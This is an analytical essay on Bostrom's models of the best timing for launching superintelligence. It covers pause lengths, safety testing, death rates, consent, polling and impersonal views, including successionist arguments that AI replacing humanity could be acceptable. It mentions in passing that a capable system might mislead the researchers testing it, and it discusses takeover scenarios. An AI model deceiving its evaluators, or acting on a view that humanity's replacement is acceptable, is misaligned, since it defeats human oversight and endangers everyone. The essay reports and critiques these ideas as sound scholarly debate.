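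In the middle column, the risk at launch is 19 per cent in the first model, 15 in the second, 25 in the third and 21 in the last. A person with all the realistic preferences added in these models would still accept roughly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

The figure of 0.74 may overstate how much risk people would accept. Leaving discounting and quality aside, someone with that attitude would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and double her remaining years, but would accept if heads multiplied them by 2.6. With 40 years left, she would take an even chance of dying today or living about 104 more years. Plenty of people would surely refuse. Bostrom also tries a more cautious figure of 0.65, which lengthens the 8.4-year delay only to 9.0 years. But studies of ordinary lifespans are weak evidence of how people would value a thousand years, and someone who saw little point in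 living past 150 would have much less reason to hurry.

### A pause before launch

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety work probably will not advance at a constant rate, so Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has yet built a system that could be launched, and researchers have to practise on weaker ones. In Phase 2, the system exists, and its developers hold it back while they study it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with safety work. He expects safety work to advance rapidly at the start of Phase 2 and much more slowly once researchers have dealt with the easier problems.

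One of Bostrom's eight scenarios begins with five years of Phase 1, during which the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. In Phase 2, once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it falls to 39 per cent by the end of Phase 1, to 27 per cent after the first three and a half months of Phase 2, and to 20 per cent a year later. In his model, the best choice at that point is to launch, because waiting another year would lower the risk by only about one more percentage point.

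The best pause in this case is about 1.3 years. It would be nine months if the starting risk were 20 per cent, and 2.2 years if it were 80 per cent. Across all eight scenarios, with starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent, the best pause is never longer than 6.3 years.

Under the model, if the people in charge could shorten Phase 1, the years before the pause, then in the example above they should skip it entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. They would launch five years earlier, at a risk of about 26 per cent instead of 20. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that Phase 1 may be hard to shorten or lengthen much, because it depends on technical difficulty and competition between companies, whereas a company or government could deliberately choose to pause.

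This advice depends on the early burst of safety progress in Phase 2, and the rates of 70 and 25 per cent are assumptions. Researchers would probably learn more from the actual system than from its predecessors. But a system capable enough to help with safety work may also be able to mislead the people studying it, which could make the burst smaller or later. If the burst were small, there would be much less reason to hurry to Phase 2.

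Death rates could also change during the pause. Waiting would be more dangerous if nearly superintelligent systems made new weapons or wars possible, and safer if a treatment for ageing could be developed without superintelligence. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best pause for a system available today with a risk of 50 per cent is 1.3 years. It would be 6.3 years if ordinary death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system existed, and 14.9 years if the discount rate were also 1.5 per cent.

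A commenter on Bostrom's forum post complained that Bostrom works out how a longevity treatment would affect the best timing for superintelligence but never estimates how likely such a treatment is. The criticism is fair, because even an expected breakthrough would change the calculation. People confident of living another century could wait several decades for safer AI and still expect to be alive when it arrived. Bostrom agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer timeline best for people alive, though he noted that such progress has been slow.

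### Testing instead of a fixed date

A fixed pause makes no use of what researchers learn during it. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and its initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by a further fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

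Before testing, the system has a 14 per cent chance of being the most dangerous kind. Failing the first test raises that chance to 28 per cent, and passing lowers it to 5 per cent. A single pass is weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five. The tests are much better at exposing terrible systems than at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

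Developers who test the system launch it only when the evidence is good enough, and keep working on it until then. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years after the system exists to about 5 years, and cuts the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, but raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People do better on average in both scenarios, because testing lets developers launch safer systems early and hold dangerous ones back. This assumes that whoever is in charge will delay when a test goes badly, which Bostrom describes as crucial.

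### Giving priority to the worst-off

The best launch date for a person depends on how many years they have left, so it can differ from the best date for the average person. In the basic formula, with a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, a woman of 80 with eight years left should want an immediate launch, because the risk is already below her threshold of 54 per cent. A man of 20 with sixty years left has a threshold of 13 per cent, so his best delay is nearly 13 years.

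A planner could add up everyone's gains and losses. A prioritarian would instead give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, such as the old, the sick and the poor. Bostrom concludes that this view favors an earlier launch of superintelligence, because these people have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them will not live until a launch is safer.

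The average person in a poor country has less time to wait for superintelligence than the average person in a rich one, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in average remaining years is smaller, because of the difference in age, but people in rich countries still have more years left.

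It is less clear that the old are worse off than the young, because although they have fewer years left, they have already lived longer. Bostrom asks us to imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. There is one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He suggests comparing whole lifespans, and does not think the younger child has a stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. In rich countries, this comparison tends to favour older people, since the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

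The main threat to Bostrom's conclusion is the view that a life is complete at about seventy, after which further years add little. On that view, an 80-year-old gains little from a longer life, whereas a 10-year-old could lose sixty important years in a catastrophe, so the best timeline would be significantly longer. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If they value their time that highly while ill, it is hard to believe they would see little point in decades of youthful health.

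This does not settle what to do when a launch that suits one group endangers another. The 80-year-old woman gains from launching today, but the launch has an even chance of killing the 20-year-old, who could have waited. Giving extra weight to the worst-off can make her gain outweigh his loss in the total, but he would still have good reason to object.

### How fast people die

The death rate in these models is problematic. The figures that follow come from putting other death rates into Bostrom's basic formula, without discounting or changes in quality, and are not his own.

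The model's constant death rate of 2.5 per cent gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but in a world of 8.2 billion people it would also mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. That is more than three times the real number, which on Bostrom's own figures is about 62 million, or 0.76 per cent.

The two figures differ because deaths are concentrated in old age. A healthy woman of 35 may have 45 years left, but she is very unlikely to die in the next ten. Assuming a constant death rate shifts many deaths from old age into the years just ahead. This exaggerates the harm of a short delay, which the model is supposed to measure.

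If the death rate stayed at 0.76 per cent, the launch threshold at 10 per cent safety progress would fall from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The best delay would rise from 9.4 years to about 20 years if the risk started at 50 per cent, and from eight months to about 11 years if it started at 20 per cent.

That overcorrects, because the model counts only people alive now, not children born later, so the group's death rate will rise as its members age. At a constant 0.76 per cent, they would live another 130 years on average. The right answer lies between the two constant rates.

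A rough compromise is to start the death rate at 0.76 per cent and raise it by a sixteenth of a percentage point each year, which again gives a life expectancy of about 40 years.

| Death rate before launch | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 0.76%, rising each year | about 7 years | about 13 years | 10% or 12% |
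| Constant 0.76% | about 11 years | about 20 years | 6% |

With a rising death rate, the threshold also depends on the launch date, so the middle row has two figures for risk. The lower figure is for the earlier launch, when people are still dying at a lower rate. A proper calculation would use life tables for each country and age group. It could change these delays by several years, but it would not justify going back to a death rate of 2.5 per cent for the coming decade.

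The correction matters most at moderate levels of risk. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best choice under Bostrom's first timing model is to launch almost at once. With more realistic death rates, the same reasoning favours waiting about seven years and launching at half the risk. The correction also weakens the argument for hurrying through Phase 1. In the example above, skipping the five years of that phase adds about 6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. About 12 per cent of people would die in those years at the model's death rate, but fewer than 4 per cent would at the actual rate, so the case for skipping them would have to rest on impatience and on how much better life would be afterwards.

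Commenters on Bostrom's forum post mostly attacked his ethical assumptions. The one who rebuilt his model found an error in the published results. With a starting risk of 95 per cent and 1 per cent yearly progress, the best delay should be 31.4 years, not 14.3. But the commenter's calculations kept Bostrom's constant death rate.

Part of Bostrom's argument still holds after the correction. Even at the actual death rate, 62 million people die each year, and on a person-affecting view a fifty-year delay would be far too long for a small further reduction in risk. But the correction undermines the impression that people alive should almost always want superintelligence within months of its becoming possible.

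### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Attempts to change the launch date could backfire, for example by pushing AI development into secret military programmes. A badly run pause could be worse than no pause, even where an ideal pause would help.

In the introduction to his forum post, he says he had also planned an analysis from the impersonal view but left it out because the text was already too long. In the comments he adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He treats it as one part of a more complicated ethical position, worth examining separately before combining it with the rest.

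The models have only two outcomes, universal death and a long, healthy life. They leave out survival under a cruel ruler, and several commenters objected that such a life could be worse than death. Adding such outcomes would lower the risk people should accept. But if AI systems with the wrong aims would spare some people, as Bostrom thinks possible, people could accept a higher risk of losing control.

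Bostrom also answered the complaint that his surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes. He replied that the patient presumably makes the final choice, and that working out the odds beforehand can help with that choice.

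## The case that consent and wider preferences must decide

A heart patient who refuses an operation decides only for himself, but nobody can refuse superintelligence this way, because a single launch would affect everyone. Bostrom replies that the patient makes the final choice, but this does not explain how eight billion people would make it. His critics also complain that his models count years of life and ignore much else that people want.

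### What a count of years leaves out

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised both points in the LessWrong comment described in the first section. Bostrom agreed that people want happy children, a world that continues and a world they can understand, and he addressed each wish separately.

He suggested that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better or by enhancing their minds. Most people already rely on devices and institutions they do not understand, but someone else does understand them. A passenger who knows nothing about aircraft can rely on engineers and accident investigators who do. If no human could follow what AI systems were doing, people would have to trust the systems' own accounts of it.

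Bostrom said the wish that the world should not end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. This answer is weak because the people who have the wish are alive today, even though it is about the future. Any full account of their interests has to include it.

Bostrom gives more attention to concern for relatives, which he argues may roughly cancel out, because grandparents who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. In the first section's example, the early launch gave the grandmother a 42 per cent chance of surviving and her grandson 70 per cent, while the late launch gave her almost none and him 95 per cent. If each valued the other's survival as much as their own, both would choose the early launch, because on average 1.12 of them would survive it, compared with 0.95 for the late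 one.

On these figures, the grandmother chooses the later date because she values her grandson's survival at least 1.7 times as much as her own. Many grandparents value a grandchild's survival above their own, but few grandchildren would be expected to put a grandparent's survival first. In such families, concern for relatives favours waiting.

Counting deaths also does not capture a difference between ordinary deaths and a catastrophe. A woman who dies of old age usually leaves behind people she loves, and they can look after what she cared about, but a failed launch would kill them too.

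Some people may not want what superintelligence offers. One commenter pointed out that many people, religious or not, are wary of transformative technology and think of Icarus or Frankenstein when they hear of plans to defeat death. They could turn down life-extending treatment, but they would still have to live in a society where most people had accepted it.

### Whether people care that humanity continues

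Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, criticized the paper's moral starting point. He compared it to asking what someone should do who does not want to die and does not mind killing others to avoid it. The comparison is unfair to the models, which give every living person's death equal weight, but his points about the future are stronger.

He observed that any earlier generation could have reasoned as Bostrom does. By the figures in Bostrom's simplest model, people in 1900 should have accepted any gamble that gave them a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, even if losing would have ended humanity. If they had lost, nobody now alive would have been born, and the model would not count that as a loss.

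Habryka also imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident that practically any elected politician would call this a catastrophe. No living person would die sooner in this case, so a model that counts only their years of life would show no loss.

Bostrom replied that governments usually act on an even narrower basis than his paper does. He said voters give little weight to people who might be born in future millennia and care relatively little about people in other countries. Habryka cited climate policy and the rules for storing nuclear waste as counterexamples. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on these than on services for current citizens, and may leave later generations worse off overall because of public debt. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future than about the present, but rightly said this was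 very different from not minding if humanity died out.

Another commenter doubted that the concern is strong, because birth rates are falling, political debate is mostly about people alive today, and emissions keep rising after decades of argument about the climate. The commenter also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. If people mainly want good lives for themselves, their families and their friends, their preferences and their welfare largely coincide, and Bostrom's models leave out little.

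Behaviour is a poor test of this, however. A family that stops driving has almost no effect on the climate, so it may keep driving and still want governments to act. A couple with one child may want humanity to continue as much as a couple with four. In the study by Schubert and colleagues, more people judged extinction uniquely bad when asked to consider its long-term consequences. Still, the commenter is right that people can want humanity to continue without wanting it enough to accept a parent's death from Alzheimer's disease.

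A small addition to Bostrom's basic formula shows how strong the wish would have to be to change the best launch date. The calculation is not his. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as *V* extra years of her own life, whether or not she lives to see it. The value she expects from a launch at time *t* then rises by

*V* × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for someone who cares only about her own years is 9.4 years, which leaves a 19 per cent risk at launch. If she would give up all 40 of her remaining years to save humanity (*V* = 40), the best delay rises only to 9.6 years. If humanity's survival matters to her as much as 1,400 years of her own life, the best delay rises to 17 years and the risk at launch falls to 8 per cent.

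A woman willing to die for humanity would wait only three months longer, which seems odd. This happens because the formula values 1,400 years of life at 35 times as much as 40. Someone who would give her life for later generations may care very little about the tenth century of her own life, and the less she cares about it, the more her wish for humanity to continue affects the best date.

### Killing 97 per cent for certain

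A commenter found a disturbing implication in Bostrom's footnote, which allows P(doom) to mean the expected share of people killed. If a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is worthwhile, so is a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gives each survivor 1,400 years of life. The plan yields an average of 42 years for each person now alive, slightly more than the 40 they can expect without superintelligence.

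The commenter expected almost everyone to find this plan morally reprehensible. But anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to the gamble, which would probably leave nobody to continue the species. So anyone who rejects the plan has even more reason to reject the gamble.

Bostrom was answering this commenter when he called it misleading to describe a 97 per cent risk as acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would also give everyone an equal chance but radically unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians.

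The commenter admitted overlooking unequal outcomes but did not think they justified the gamble. The same comparison applies to the models that allow for delay. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32 per cent. In the model's count of life-years, launching then has the same value as killing nearly a third of humanity so that the rest can live for centuries.

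Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress has some force, since a developer who launches a superintelligence hopes that nobody will die. But launching is still an act, and the developer knows the risk. Much of the lottery's horror also comes from its victims never having agreed to take part. If all eight billion people had volunteered, it would be a terrible bargain, but the losers would have chosen to run the risk. People killed by a launch they had opposed would, like the lottery's actual victims, have had the risk imposed on them.

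### Whose consent, and to what

Haggstrom makes consent the central issue. In a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, he insists that no one should take such a risk with people's lives without their informed consent. In his reply to Bostrom, he concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive. He asks instead for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population", and thinks Bostrom's silence about consent suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset".

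He also considers the reply that people are confused about what they want and would favour an early launch if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he does reject accepting a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies in order to give people very long lives. That figure comes from an extreme case. Under Bostrom's basic timing model, an immediate launch is best at a 95 per cent risk only if safety work achieves nothing.

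Haggstrom does not say in his reply how large a solid majority is. If it means two-thirds of the 8.2 billion people now alive, a launch could go ahead against the wishes of about 2.7 billion. About three in ten people are under 18, and they have the most years at stake but could not vote in an ordinary election. No institution could hold a worldwide ballot today, so in practice governments, including unelected ones, would have to consent on behalf of their citizens.

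Informed consent is also difficult because the risk is unknown. A surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients died, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will almost certainly die if anyone builds superintelligence. Voters could still give meaningful consent, as patients do when they try an experimental drug, if the people asking were honest about how little anyone knows.

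Some people would vote on mistaken beliefs about the risk. That is a reason to inform them better before they decide. Similarly, a doctor whose patient overestimates the danger of an operation should explain the figures again, but may not operate without the patient's consent. Mistaken beliefs can lead people to accept too much risk as easily as too little.

If seeking consent took a two-year campaign and vote, some 124 million people would die in that time at the current death rate. An earlier launch could not have saved all of them, but some would gladly have taken the risk. Haggstrom's rule requires a solid majority for a launch but nobody's permission for a delay, so a dying woman who wants to go ahead can lose even if most people agree with her.

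One defence of treating a launch and a delay differently is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. A launch might kill people who would otherwise have lived for decades, whereas a delay leaves people to die of illnesses they already have. This supports asking more of those who want to launch. But it does not fully justify a ban, because a ban uses the law to stop others from trying to save the dying woman, which goes beyond failing to save her.

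### What Americans tell pollsters

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely, and strong public support for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement.

Future of Life Institute (2025) also surveyed US adults that month. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) and AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) present two later American surveys. Common Dreams reported on a poll by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers one that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

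| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 US adults | Whether government has done too little, about the right amount or too much to regulate AI | 65%, 26%, 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safe deployment, an outright ban or no restrictions | A majority for safe deployment |
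| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | Pausing AI development or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64%, 27%, 8% |

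In the Politico poll, 48 per cent want a pause and 31 per cent want developers to carry on, so neither side has a majority. The poll cannot settle whether developers need the public's consent to carry on or a government needs majority support before it restricts an industry.

Support was 20 points higher in the Data for Progress poll. Sampling error would account for only a few points of that gap, and part of the rest may come from polling likely voters instead of all adults. The questions also differed. Data for Progress asked about one proposal that combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so its result does not show how many people would support the ban alone. According to Common Dreams, the ban would cover AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. A respondent could support that ban and still want a controllable superintelligence to look for a cure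 for cancer.

Poll results also depend on the options offered. According to The Blaze, people in the Politico poll could choose to pause development "to mitigate risks" or to let it continue unabated, which left no obvious answer for those who wanted it to continue more slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When the AI Policy Institute offered a middle option, most voters preferred measures for safe deployment to a ban.

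Some respondents may take "pause" to mean "be careful". In the Future of Life Institute survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. These shares total far more than 100 per cent, so many people apparently support both, even though the two are incompatible.

The AP-NORC question was about AI in general, and people can think it is moving too fast for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and that he could do nothing to control AI. People under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. This may be because the young have more to lose from an early launch, but it may also be because they have longer careers ahead of them.

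Events may also have influenced the answers to the Politico poll, which took place days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. In the poll, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These add up to 63 per cent, but only 48 per cent of respondents wanted a pause, so at least 15 per cent saw a moderate risk or worse and did not choose a pause. They may have thought the benefits worth the risk, or doubted that a pause would work.

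These results are therefore weak evidence about the bargain Bostrom describes. Haggstrom guesses, without citing survey evidence, that if you asked an average person what risk of extinction in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, she would find the question absurd and reject even 1 per cent. A useful poll would have to state the risk, the benefit and the alternative. It might ask people to choose between a launch in 2030 with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and one in 2045 with a 2 per cent chance, either of which could give survivors centuries of good health. Asking half the sample about their own prospects and the other half about their children's would show how far welfare and preferences differ.

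All six surveys also covered only the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population. Even a unanimous American vote would fall far short of the worldwide majority that Haggstrom wants. People in a poorer country, with worse medical care and shorter lives, might accept more risk, or less if they expected American companies to keep most of the benefits.

### A decision for Congress

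In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill that Data for Progress asked about. It would ban superintelligence outright and halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator set safety rules. They had not introduced it in Congress when Common Dreams reported the poll. President Trump rejected a ban, saying America should lead the AI race.

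Sanders presents the bill as a way to give the public a say. At a forum in Washington that month, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, he said the public had "virtually no input" into AI and that a handful of very rich people had made nearly all the decisions. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 53 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the question did not mention a ban. Senator Chris Van Hollen's call for mandatory safeguards and testing is closer to what most voters in the AI Policy Institute survey preferred.

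An act of Congress would have a much better claim to public consent than a decision by a company's board. But a permanent ban would also bind people who might later want to take the risk, perhaps because they had fallen ill or safety research had gone well. The Statement on Superintelligence at least gives conditions for lifting the prohibition it calls for.

Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long, or forever, if it results from a broad political movement against AI than if officials design it for practical reasons. This concern conflicts with the argument from consent, because the movement would have a stronger claim than the officials to speak for the public. Congress could reduce the conflict by passing a ban that expired every two years unless renewed. Elected representatives would then have to approve further delay as well as a launch, though people outside the United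 States would still have no vote on either.

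## Views that give people alive no special weight

On an impersonal view, the lives of people not yet born count as much as anyone's. Even a worldwide vote on superintelligence would leave these people out, and there could be so many of them that the eight billion people now alive would barely affect the total. People who hold this view disagree about superintelligence. Some conclude that the world should wait until it can be made safe, even if everyone now alive dies first. Others think AI systems could live worthwhile lives of their own, so humanity could give way to them without much loss.

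### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives the universe could support with energy that now goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live at once. If they lived for about a century each, every second of delay in colonising the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom's larger estimate counts computer simulations of people instead of biological people. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second and a human brain perhaps 10¹⁷, so the same stars could support 10³⁸ simulated people.

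Bostrom concludes from these figures that reducing the risk of extinction is worth a long delay. A delay loses only the years before colonisation starts, whereas extinction loses all of them. Suppose a civilisation could use these resources at a steady rate for *T* years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a fraction *q* then gains about *q* × *T* years of civilisation, so it is worth any delay shorter than that. Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million.

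By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one part in a billion. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay for people alive was 9.4 years in Bostrom's basic timing model, or about 13 with more realistic death rates. An impersonal planner would wait about 170 years, until the risk was roughly one in a hundred million. Nobody alive today would live to see the launch unless someone found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence.

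The planner counts the deaths of people alive today. If each of 8.2 billion people lost 1,400 years of life by waiting, the total loss would be about 11 trillion years. But 10²³ people living for a billion years would have a total of 10³² years of life. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in nine million trillion would make up for the loss to people alive. The planner may therefore think a dying woman's life matters exactly as much as a future person's and still let her die, because future people so heavily outnumber those alive.

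Bostrom points out that non-utilitarians who value relationships, character or art can also reach this conclusion, provided that they add up value across people and give distant years nearly full weight. Discounting makes a large difference, since at a rate of 3 per cent, a percentage point of risk usually justifies less than a year's delay. Utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods, though Bostrom notes that they may find it hard to avoid altogether if their actions could affect infinitely many people.

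In the essay, Bostrom also considers what follows if possible people do not count. He first supposes that nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from space colonisation. Each of the six billion people alive in 2003 would then lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He calls that a large disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

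But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a life-extending breakthrough in our time below about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of living a billion years equals 10 million expected years, if later years are as good as earlier ones. People alive would then have a strong reason to avoid extinction, and just as strong a reason to survive until the benefits arrived. Bostrom concluded that someone who counts only the interests of people alive should emphasise speed, and should weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He quantified that trade-off in his 2026 models.

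### AI as humanity's successor

Bostrom's larger estimate assumes that a life inside a computer can be worth living. Successionists go further and think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview, he gives four reasons why he thinks more intelligent beings will inevitably succeed humanity. First, no organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton allows that these beings could be humans augmented by AI.

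Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the outcome he predicts. He argues that humans can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but that they will understand the minds they design and can change them deliberately. Those minds can then design others. He ranks this development with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. He thinks people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring and take pride in them, and he considers humanity's record rather poor. In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk, he recommends meeting AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton said at a 2023 conference that some AI systems might be more like citizens than tools, and that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical.

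Yudkowsky and Soares quote a starker remark by Sutton in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's companion site. Sutton imagined AI systems taking over and killing everyone, then asked, "Is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life"? Yet he told Patel that any change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. These positions are hard to combine, because if no organisation can speak for humanity, none can volunteer on its behalf, and a person who wanted no part in the succession could not decline.

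Patel accepted Sutton's four reasons but not his optimism. Even if AI systems are our offspring, we still need to ask what they will do. Nazis were human too, he said, and people would be right to worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He thought people should at least try to give AI systems good values, as parents do with children.

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are. Most people think it wrong to damage the climate for profit, even though those harmed would not have existed without that choice. Shiller sees no clear moral line between making the future worse and passing up a chance to make it much better.

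Shiller then assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that are conscious, creative and loving but do not age and are less prone to cruelty. If such minds also used fewer resources, the planet could support more and better lives without humans. Medicine might improve human beings instead, but he expects designing good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that evolution shaped for other purposes. A few small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity.

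Shiller rules out forcing this on people alive or asking anyone to commit suicide. Under his proposal, humanity would shrink over several generations, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. His argument therefore doesn't support a rapid transition, let alone one that kills people. It also depends on people alive losing little, which is doubtful for a couple who badly want grandchildren. Shiller accepts that a sceptic could reasonably hold that we would never know whether artificial minds were conscious.

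Some people alive today might see artificial successors as a benefit. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could make present lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who see AI as a way to carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy beyond the planet.

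Other impersonal theories are much worse for people alive. As *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains, if pleasure is all that matters and a superintelligence acts on that truth, it has reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from optimal for this, so everyone would die. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans as a compromise and using the remaining hundred billion or so galaxies for pleasure. Reserving one galaxy would reduce the total pleasure by only about a hundred-billionth, so even someone who accepts the theory has almost no reason to kill the people alive. Since there is plenty of room for both people alive and the distant future, the serious conflict between their interests is over delay and risk.

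### What would replace us

Yudkowsky and Soares share many of the successionists' values. They care about minds that run on transistors and want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. But they dispute that a rushed superintelligence would be a worthy successor. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might have no interest in creating other conscious beings. They argue that most possible minds would not value variety or tolerance, so the first superintelligence could take every resource within reach and prevent any other civilisation from arising.

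An AI civilisation could be enormous and intricate and still contain nothing good for anyone. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. The shows are all different, but no conscious being exists to watch them.

This reply depends on a forecast, and a successionist with a more hopeful forecast could accept the rest of it. They also object that killing everyone who stands in the way would be a grotesque tragedy in itself, whatever came afterwards, and this objection does not depend on a forecast.

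They also see no conflict between protecting people alive and protecting the long-term future, because backing off from superintelligence serves both. That follows if, as they believe, a launch would almost certainly kill everyone. A patient with three years to live who puts the risk at 10 per cent, however, does face a conflict between the two.

### Barnett's challenge to the case for delay

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who favours faster development, starts from the same impersonal view but reaches a different conclusion. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers AI systems that do not share human preferences, and he develops the argument in a later essay.

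He argues that an asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nobody to colonise the universe, whereas AI systems that killed or displaced humanity would still be there and would probably go on to build a civilisation. Bostrom's own 2003 definition describes an existential risk as a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life or to its potential, and AI systems built on Earth would qualify as such life. Their takeover would be an astronomical loss only if the civilisation they built was much worse than one that humans would have built.

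Barnett's next premise is that the lives of AI systems would count. Utilitarians who value pleasure care about any conscious being, and those who value preferences care about anything that has them. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably be conscious, because consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and because many leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information. Even an AI devoted to making paperclips might enjoy the work, just as a person might enjoy owning a luxury watch.

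The comparison with octopuses is weak because humans and octopuses both evolved with neurons and with bodies to keep alive, and software might achieve similar abilities without either. A commenter noted that many people who expect a catastrophe think of intelligence simply as skill at reaching goals. If that skill does not require consciousness, the evolution of consciousness in both humans and octopuses is little evidence that AI would be conscious.

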